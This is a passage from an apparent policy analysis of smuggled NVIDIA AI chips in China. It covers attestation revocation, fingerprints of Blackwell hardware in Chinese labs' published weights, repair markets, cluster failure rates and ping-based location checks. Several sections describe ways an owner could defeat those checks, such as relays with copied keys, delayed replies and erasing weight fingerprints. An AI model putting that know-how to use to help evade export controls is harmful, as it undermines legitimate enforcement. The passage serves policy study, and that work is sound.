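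Other investigators have found similar purchases. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to *Reuters* reporting covered in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. In 2024 C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents for the *New York Times* and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips.

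A purchase date does not prove that a chip was smuggled, because some of these chips could have entered China lawfully and changed hands later. The A100 needed no special license for China before October 2022, and NVIDIA designed the A800 to comply with the rules of that time. Before revoking chips based on a procurement notice, an issuer would have to rule out lawful import and identify the individual chips, but C4ADS's summaries give models, quantities and prices.

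### Who would notice a revocation

The known and suspected users fall into four groups, which differ in how often they deal with someone who might check a chip's certificate and care about the result.

**Private training clusters** are the least exposed. The best-known alleged case is the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in its own data center in Inner Mongolia. Six unnamed sources had earlier told The Information that DeepSeek used "several thousand" smuggled Blackwells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. NVIDIA disputed the story.

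If these accounts are right, DeepSeek owns the chips, writes the training software and holds the data, so it is the only party that would rely on the chips' certificates. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights and sells online access to the models, but neither involves a GPU's certificate.

Some private clusters belong to companies other than AI labs. Epoch AI lists an order of about 2,400 GPUs, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by NVIDIA staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed. So even a private buyer may be inspected by an outsider around the time of purchase, but an inspection that early tends to happen before anyone has a reason to revoke a chip's identity.

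DeepSeek's chips may have been inspected in another country before they were smuggled into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays The Information's report that smugglers had the chips installed in data centers in countries that permitted the sale, waited for the server companies to inspect them, then took the machines apart and shipped them to China. A certificate check during the inspection would have found nothing wrong, because the chips were still at their declared location.

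**Universities and state bodies** are easier to identify because many publish their contracts, but they have little more to lose from revocation. A hospital that analyzes its own scans or an institute that runs its own simulations has no outside customer who would ask for attestation. At most, a research partner might ask for it before sharing confidential data. Publicity and sanctions are more likely to trouble these buyers than a failed certificate check. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026), some military-linked universities have tried to rent H200s as well as buy them.

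**Chinese clouds that serve Chinese customers** do have a potential relying party, the customer. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes one reported deal. According to financing documents obtained by Bloomberg, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China. The servers contained B300s, a type of Blackwell chip. Their owner, a Beijing drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

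The reported price was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. A customer willing to pay that much presumably knows why the chips are expensive. It could demand attestation, but it would learn from a revocation only what it already knew, and if it refused the servers, it would not get the computing power it was paying for.

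The lender is a less obvious relying party. The drone distributor borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank and pledged the servers and the rental contract as security. A bank cares what it could sell the servers for if the borrower defaulted. If many customers in China insisted on attestation, revocation would lower that price and make such loans harder to get. There is little sign that they do, and Epoch AI notes that reselling these chips is legal within China. But a Chinese bank or hospital that rents GPUs for confidential data might well insist on attestation, so revocation inside China is most likely to hurt owners who rent to such customers.

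**Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely** are mostly not smuggled. They are the most exposed because their operators want to buy more chips from NVIDIA and work under governments that may cooperate with the United States. Chinese companies take the risk seriously. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to secure remote capacity before Washington could restrict it. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia within days of the restriction, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

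A legal rule was enough to end that deal without anyone revoking a certificate, because the data center operator had something to lose by ignoring the rule. Revocation could add to such pressure, for example by showing every customer of a foreign data center which machines to avoid. But it would add the most pressure where regulators already have other ways to apply it, and the least in private clusters in China, where they have few.

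Nobody knows how many smuggled chips each of the three groups in China has. Vendors told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and in one case 2,000, which suggests there are many mid-sized buyers besides the famous labs. Some of these buyers may rent out their chips. The premise that a diverted chip has no relying party except its owner looks sound for private clusters, and plausible but less certain for commercial clouds.

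### How published weights revealed the hardware

Closed clusters are not necessarily secret. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which presents evidence that several Chinese labs had used Blackwells. The evidence comes entirely from the labs' model weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. The labs had released these weights for anyone to download.

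The method relies on the random-looking starting values that the developer gives a model's weights before training. A program called a pseudorandom number generator computes these values from a single number, the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same values.

A GPU divides this work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread computes its own series of numbers and places them at regular intervals along the list of weights. In a simplified case with three threads, thread 1 fills positions 1, 4 and 7, but with four threads it fills positions 1, 5 and 9. The numbers are the same, but most of them go in different positions, so the pattern depends on how many threads the GPU uses.

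That count depends in turn on the type of chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that for a large enough job the common PyTorch software uses 2,048 threads on each of the GPU's processor cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors:

- H100 SXM, H200 and H800 (Hopper): 132 cores × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- B200 and B300 (Blackwell): 148 cores × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
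- GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell): 152 cores × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

Training then overwrites most of the starting values. A few survive almost intact, such as weights reserved for words that never came up in training, and the rest keep a faint statistical relationship to their original values. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper on tracing where language models come from, used a different method and found something similar. It showed that the seed gives a model small biases before training that remain detectable afterward.

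To read the traces, DePue's team searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. They then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights they had kept out of the search.

With so many attempts, some combination will fit fairly well by luck. The team measured each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above what chance would normally produce. They expected the best accidental match in the whole search to reach about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

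Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. For two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the team reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

### Which models matched Blackwell

The six models come from four labs. The last column gives the team's best estimate of how many GPUs each final training run needed, assuming the lab trained the model on the type of chip that produced its starting values.

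| Model | Released | Matching chips | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

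Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the table probably shows five original training runs. Earlier models from all four labs matched Hopper. Ant Group's switch was especially recent, since a model it released in August 2026 still matched Hopper. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also matched Hopper.

A Hopper match doesn't show whether a lab broke export rules, because the H800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, leaves the same pattern as the H100 and H200. The Blackwell result is stronger evidence of a violation because those chips need a US license for export to China, and nobody has reported one.

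The team estimated how many GPUs each run used by dividing the computation needed for training by the speed of the chips, assuming they ran at 35% of their maximum speed for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs for DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For the Blackwell models, the possible range is much wider than the best estimates, running from 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs for Kimi K3.

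The five best estimates total 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs, or about 2% of Epoch AI's median count of 466,000 chips. The labs surely use more chips for experiments and serving customers, and some of the GPUs may be abroad. Even so, the best-documented training runs account for only a small part of the chips that smugglers are thought to have moved. The other owners have published nothing that would allow similar estimates.

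### Why a match does not identify a chip

The fingerprint comes from the machine that produced the model's starting values, which may not be the machine that trained it. A lab could create the values on a single Blackwell server and then train the model on thousands of older chips. Labs normally have no reason to do this, so the model was probably trained on Blackwell chips, but the fingerprint doesn't prove it.

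AMD's MI300X, which also needs a license for China, is another possible explanation, because it produces the same layouts as the Blackwells when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. The team ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values where the two companies' chips give slightly different results. Owen reports that the published weights matched NVIDIA in 363 cases and AMD in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, but the team still considers AMD very unlikely because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no clear benefit.

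The weights also cannot show where the chips were. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K3's fingerprint fits either source equally well. The fingerprint does rule out the servers in Qingyang as the origin of K3's starting values, because K3 matches chips with 152 cores and those servers contain B300s, which have 148. The reported rental also began after K3's release.

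Anyone considering revocation would need to know whether a company owns or rents its chips. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented chips in Thailand, the data center's operator might respond to pressure and investigators could visit the building, but neither is likely if it used its own servers in China.

Labs can probably hide this kind of evidence in the future. The US official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of its American chips, but V4-Flash still carried the pattern two months later. Now that the method is public, a lab could produce its starting values on an ordinary processor or shuffle them before training.

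Even a lab that took no such precautions would not reveal which individual GPUs it used. Any Blackwell with the same number of active cores turns the same seed into the same starting values, and only because of this could DePue's team confirm its matches on physical chips. The pattern therefore identifies a type of chip, which NVIDIA has sold in very large numbers, mostly to lawful customers. It contains no serial number or key. Investigators can use it to decide which lab to look into, but to revoke that lab's chips, NVIDIA would have to get their identities from another source, such as a server maker's shipping records or an inspector inside the data center.

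## What a closed cluster needs from outside

In June 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told shareholders that data centers built with smuggled chips would fail because smugglers can't get NVIDIA's support or repairs (Stan 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). An NVIDIA spokesperson had made the same argument a year earlier, calling the use of restricted chips without approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

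If Huang is right, a cluster can stay closed for a few months but not for years. The owner would eventually need a part or an update from NVIDIA or one of its partners, and that supplier could check the chip and refuse. This is the most serious objection to the argument against revocation, partly because such a check requires no change to the chips.

Revocation puts pressure on a cluster's owner only if the owner needs something from a supplier after the revocation, the supplier learns which chip it is for, and the supplier is willing to refuse. An electricity company, for example, supplies a cluster continuously but never sees a chip's certificate, so revoking the certificate doesn't cut off the power. The table applies these three tests to the main inputs.

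| Input | When the owner needs it | Does the supplier see the chip's identity? | Would the supplier refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before each training run | No | Some would refuse the company, whatever its chips |
| Published model weights | Once, then again for each newer model | No | No |
| Drivers and libraries | Once, with optional updates | No | NVIDIA might, but anyone can pass on a copy |
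| Firmware | Already installed, with optional updates | Not usually | NVIDIA and server makers might |
| Repairs and spare parts | Repeatedly | Yes, if the repairer looks | NVIDIA would, but independent shops do not |
| Staff | All the time | Yes | Rarely, though some may inform |

### Training data and model weights

Training data is easy to bring in because it consists of ordinary files. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* relays a Wall Street Journal report that four Chinese tech workers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of AI training data. Their company had rented 300 servers with NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data center. After months of preparation, they carried the data by hand because sending it online without attracting attention would have taken too long, and they split the drives among four people to avoid alarming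 Malaysian customs.

The company rented these chips, so the case does not involve diversion, but it shows that a large training set can reach a cluster without crossing a network, and so without passing any online service that might check the chips. The owner of a diverted cluster in China has an easier job, since much of the data is probably in the country already. The data center did ask its Chinese customer to register a company locally, after Singapore, where the customer had registered its subsidiary, tightened its controls.

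Some training data comes from suppliers that would not knowingly provide it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a method called distillation, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Kratsios said Moonshot ran an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between ways of reaching the American models to avoid detection.

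Anthropic can cut off a customer it catches collecting its models' answers to train another model, but it has to recognize the customer from accounts and patterns of use. The requests can come from any computer, and a lab can save the answers as text and later train on them with whatever chips it has. Revoking those chips' certificates would not help Anthropic detect the requests.

A cluster that only runs a finished model needs much less from outside. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on one portable drive. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back and does not learn which chips run them. A developer can avoid this by releasing an encrypted model only to chips that pass attestation.

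How much an owner can do with one download depends on how good the published (open-weight) models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, to find when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

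Other measures give a slightly longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. Mozilla found that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

After an owner downloads a model, the lag grows by a day every day until they download a newer one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. But the model would still work as well as before, so a company that uses it to write software could continue for as long as the chips last.

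Published models have also become far more useful since early 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025. They consider the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. An owner who cannot train a model can therefore get much more out of a closed cluster now than two years ago.

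Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so an owner who downloads one can run it or train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Developers could also stop publishing their models. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would have had little power over Moonshot, and copies already downloaded would have kept working.

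### Drivers, libraries and firmware

A GPU needs a driver, which lets the operating system control it, and libraries such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which programs use to run calculations on it. NVIDIA offers both on its public website, and the PyTorch training software is open source. The computer that downloads these files needs neither a GPU nor a GPU's certificate, and one copy can be installed on thousands of machines. NVIDIA could require a customer account for every download, but a single account holder could defeat the rule by sharing the files.

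The owner might need software updates from outside the cluster. New models sometimes need newer libraries, which may need a newer driver. An owner who stopped updating could still run everything that ran before, but might need some engineering work to run next year's models. NVIDIA does eventually drop old chips from new software, but only after several years. CUDA 13, released in 2025, ended support for GPU generations from 2017 and earlier. To cut off smuggled H100s this way, NVIDIA would have to end support for every lawful customer's H100s too.

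Firmware gives NVIDIA more control, because a GPU checks its firmware for NVIDIA's signature when it starts, and the owner cannot write a substitute. However, a smuggled GPU arrives with signed firmware already installed. Later versions mainly fix bugs and security holes, and an owner can get them from a lawful customer, since the same file works on many GPUs.

An owner who went without firmware updates would be running chips with known faults, which is a real risk if the cluster is on the internet but a smaller one if it is air-gapped. Withholding updates would stop the chips only if the old firmware were designed to stop working without them, as some licensing proposals require.

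### Independent repair shops

Repair comes closest to passing all three tests. Hardware keeps breaking, a repairer has the chip in hand and can read its serial number, and NVIDIA has to refuse because it cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. Elsewhere, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to a Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

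In China, independent companies do the repairs instead. In mid-2025 Reuters learned of about a dozen such companies and interviewed two in Shenzhen. These two mainly fixed H100s but also took A100s and other chips. They tested software, repaired fans, circuit boards and memory faults, and replaced broken parts.

The co-owner of one company said it had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. Business was good enough that the owners set up a separate company for AI chips, which can repair up to 500 a month. It has a room for 256 servers, where staff test repaired chips in conditions like those of a customer's data center. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

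The second company rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025. It can fix up to 200 AI chips a month and charges about 10% of a GPU's original price.

The companies reported these numbers themselves, and they describe capacity, not completed repairs. The companies' success rate and the source of their spare parts are unknown. If all dozen companies had the larger one's capacity, they could repair 72,000 chips a year. TechRadar also suggested a total in the tens of thousands, but it was extrapolating from the same interviews.

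These shops have no reason to turn away revoked chips. Buying, selling and repairing banned NVIDIA chips is legal in China, and a shop that refused diverted chips would lose most of its customers. The people Reuters interviewed did worry about attracting attention from either government and asked not to be named.

Chinese regulators may have their own objections to some of the chips. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes Moonshot as having avoided Chinese import controls as well as US export controls. A Chinese inspector could shut down a cluster for violating the Chinese import controls, whether or not NVIDIA had revoked the chips' identities.

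### How fast a cluster wears out without repairs

Suppose an owner could find no repair shop at all. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a rough idea of how quickly the cluster would shrink. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory, or 220 in total. As a yearly rate:

*(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09, or 9% a year*

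If each of these faults destroyed a GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 7,500 left after three years. Over that period, it would deliver about 87% of the computing it would have delivered without failures. A three-month training run on 2,000 GPUs, roughly the size of the largest runs that Unemployment Labs attributed to Chinese labs, would lose fewer than 50.

The calculation overstates permanent losses in a cluster like Meta's, because many faults clear when an operator resets the GPU, and one unreliable GPU can cause several interruptions. But 54 days is too short to show the effects of age, and Meta maintains its machines well. Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often. They said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance.

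The next table shows how many of 10,000 GPUs would still work without repairs, at Meta's failure rate and at the repair trade's estimate. It assumes, for simplicity, that failures are spread evenly between the second and fifth years.

| After | At Meta's rate | At the repair trade's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| 2 years | 8,300 | 10,000 |
| 3 years | 7,500 | 6,700 |
| 4 years | 6,800 | 3,300 |
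| 5 years | 6,200 | 0 |

The two columns differ little for the first three years and much more after that. The second column is probably too pessimistic, because people who repair GPUs for a living see the worst ones and profit when owners believe GPUs need regular repair. Still, an owner who wants to keep the same GPUs for five years has much more reason to worry about repairs than one who plans to replace them after three.

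Losses would also be scattered across servers. Most of these GPUs sit in servers of eight, and large training jobs normally use all eight. At Meta's failure rate, 75% of the GPUs would survive three years, but only about 10% of the servers (0.75^8 ≈ 0.10), or about 130 of the original 1,250, would still have eight working GPUs. The owner would need technicians who could do basic repairs, moving working GPUs out of damaged servers to make complete ones. They could fill about 940 servers with the 7,500 surviving GPUs.

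The repair trade seems large enough to handle a closed cluster's repairs. At Meta's fault rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 75 faults a month, and the larger of the two Shenzhen companies can handle 500 a month. If each repair cost 10% of a GPU's original price, a year of repairs would cost about 0.9% of the original price of all the GPUs.

At the same rate, 466,000 smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median estimate, would need about 42,000 repairs a year. A dozen companies could manage that if they averaged just under 300 repairs a month each, which is between the capacities of the two companies Reuters interviewed.

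### Whole racks are harder to maintain

Huang's objection is more convincing for the newest equipment. NVIDIA mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs, wired so that they can work as one machine. At Meta's rate, each rack would have six or seven GPU faults a year, in addition to any cooling or cable problems. A shop that is good at fixing single H100s may not be able to maintain such a rack.

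At least one rack has reached China anyway. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of a GB300 rack at a site in Shanghai. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. The Huang in the title is Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. The company Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for the $14M loan. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to ordinary business.

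The loan suggests that the lender expected the rack to hold its value without NVIDIA's support, though it does not prove that the rack was working. DeepSeek's reported cluster is better evidence that chips can do useful work without that support. If the US official who said its Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia was right, DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that NVIDIA could not lawfully service. Moonshot's models are weaker evidence because the company may have trained them on racks in Thailand that their owner could get repaired in the normal way.

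### People who know the hardware

Lawful customers can call NVIDIA's engineers when a large cluster malfunctions. The owner of a diverted cluster has to hire people who can fix it without that help, and may lose days of computing while they diagnose a fault that NVIDIA has seen before.

China has many suitable engineers, because its companies have used NVIDIA chips lawfully for years and still do. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025. Engineers who run these machines learn skills they can use on smuggled H200s, and on H100s, which belong to the same generation. They have fewer lawful Blackwells at home to learn on, although some have presumably gained experience by renting them abroad.

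Of the outsiders a closed cluster relies on, staff are also the most likely to know that it contains diverted chips. An engineer who objects can resign or talk to a journalist or investigator. Unnamed sources told The Information about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, for example. Such a tip can lead investigators to a building or a middleman, whether or not anyone has revoked the chips' identities.

### When NVIDIA refuses

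NVIDIA's refusal to supply a customer has not always kept its chips from reaching that customer. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that NVIDIA says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by the summer of 2025. According to shipping records, over $800 million of equipment containing NVIDIA chips went to Megaspeed in the following eight months.

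If a blocked customer could still receive new equipment on that scale, a support desk could easily miss a single diverted GPU sent in for repair. A middleman in Malaysia might return one under the original buyer's name and ask for a warranty replacement. Nobody has reported such a scheme, but revocation could help stop it. If every authorized repairer checked a GPU's status before accepting it, the middleman would get no replacement. A shared list of serial numbers would work almost as well, since the repairer has the GPU in hand and needs no cryptographic proof that it is genuine.

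Huang has become less dismissive of smuggling. A congressman quoted in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) said that Huang admitted under oath on December 1 that some chips had been diverted, after denying it in earlier statements. Two days later, Huang told senators that computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone.

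Buyers' behavior contradicts his claim that smuggled data centers fail, though those admissions do not. In 2025, when repair shops were already busy fixing older chips, traders told Reuters that Chinese demand was moving to the B200, at over 3 million yuan for an eight-chip server. Buyers with several years' experience of smuggled chips would not keep paying such prices if the machines soon became useless.

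Withholding support therefore makes a closed cluster more expensive but doesn't stop it, at least for ordinary eight-GPU servers. At Meta's failure rate, an owner with no repair shops but with technicians who could swap GPUs could keep 10,000 of them running for three years by buying about 2,700 spares at the start. The spares would add 27% to the cost of the GPUs, so a buyer with a fixed budget would get a cluster about a fifth smaller.

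## Location checks and chips that do not answer

An authorized repairer can refuse a diverted chip only if somebody sends it in. Location checks would let the maker or a regulator look for missing chips even if their owners never ask for service. A server regularly contacts each exported chip and estimates its location from how long the reply takes. The owner of a closed cluster will probably block the replies, but the server's operator then has a list of the chips that do not reply. Court files and the traces in published models rarely identify individual chips.

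### How a signed reply limits distance

Brass and Aarne described the method in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
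3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature, so it knows which chip answered.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step uses a formula that also appears in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying and locating rented GPUs:

*maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed*

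Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a company declares that its chip is in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore gets a signed reply after 3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The 3-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, though it doesn't show which building the chip is in.

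The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds. The reply time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the server doesn't allow for it, the server's estimate of the chip's maximum distance grows by 500 km.

Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how Kohls and Diaz (2022) used optimization to find the most likely position from such distances. An unsigned briefing also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites work by Kohls and colleagues that achieved a median error below 100 km. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for such methods.

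Location checks may not require new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a firmware update that would give each chip a secret key, protected storage for it and a narrow channel for answering landmark servers. Brass and Aarne estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the owner of a closed cluster decides whether to install new firmware, so an update would do little to find chips that smugglers have already moved.

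### What an owner can fake

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply by a few milliseconds. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the chip cannot sign a number before receiving it and no signal can travel faster than light.

Because of this difference, the servers should go where owners declare their chips to be. If the declared location is Singapore, a server there is useful because only a chip nearby can reply quickly. A server in Shanghai would be of little use, because a smuggler there could delay every reply by 40 milliseconds to make the chip appear to be as far away as Singapore. The check therefore works best as a way for owners to prove that their chips are where they declared them to be. Brass and Aarne consider this easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and think it is probably worth solving first.

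An owner who delays a chip's reply makes its location vaguer but doesn't produce a false one. In *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Mulligan (2025) describes an unusually wide range of possible locations as a warning sign in itself.

Fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is. Internet traffic usually takes detours and waits in queues, so a server might assume only 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time to get a realistic estimate. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct private fiber line could answer in 10 milliseconds, and the server would place it 500 km away. IAPS warns about such lines, known as dark fiber. A server can avoid the error by assuming the fastest possible signal. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. In the Johor example, the chip could then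 be up to 450 km from Singapore, which is still far from China.

The owner could also set up a relay, a computer close to the landmark server that answers on behalf of a distant chip. If only the chip has the private key, the relay must forward the number to the chip and wait for the signature, so the reply still arrives late. If the owner has copied the key out of the chip, the relay can sign the number itself. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer every check while the GPU worked in China, and the quick replies would show only that a copy of the key was near the server.

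Tee and Happel take this threat seriously because smugglers have physical access to the chips. Their paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, proposes recognizing each GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. These differences are harder to copy into another computer than a key. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

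This kind of fingerprint identifies an individual chip, unlike the pattern that Unemployment Labs found in published model weights, which identifies only a type of chip. The maker or a regulator would have to record the fingerprint before the chip went missing. The tests were small, so they don't show how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of GPUs that age and run at different temperatures. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines a fingerprint with timing, but its method relies on the cooperation of whoever runs the machine. If a GPU never answers, the server has no fingerprint to compare.

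### How CSET compared the methods

Timing a chip's signed replies to messages, or pings, is one of several ways to check where it is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET paper by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen (2026), compares five kinds of location check. Three are inspections, done in person, by mail or by video. The other two are inventory management software and geolocation, which includes timed pings.

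CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The three types of geolocation show why security mattered so much. The figures below are from Brass and Aarne.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weakness |
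|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The chip reports a position worked out from satellite signals | 3–100 m | Equipment to fake the signals costs as little as $200 |
| Network surroundings | The chip reports nearby cell towers, Wi-Fi networks or its internet address | 50–500 m | It relies on public systems that are easy to manipulate |
| Ping | A server times the chip's signed reply | 10–1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs well-placed servers |

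The only type of location check that passed is the least precise, but an error of several hundred kilometers often doesn't matter for telling Malaysia from China. GPS would be far more precise, but only if the owner were honest, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that it works poorly inside data centers.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of ping checks and physical inspections and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

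The result holds across so many scenarios that it does not depend on one guess about prices or smuggling rates. But all the scenarios came from the same model, and a method with a low cost per detection may still miss some kinds of diversion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping checks have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

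CSET recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald also favor combining methods, using ping checks first and then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. They warn that an owner could use AI to fake the video.

Sending inspectors is expensive for BIS, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but that would still not be enough. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet.

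Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### Fleet Intelligence

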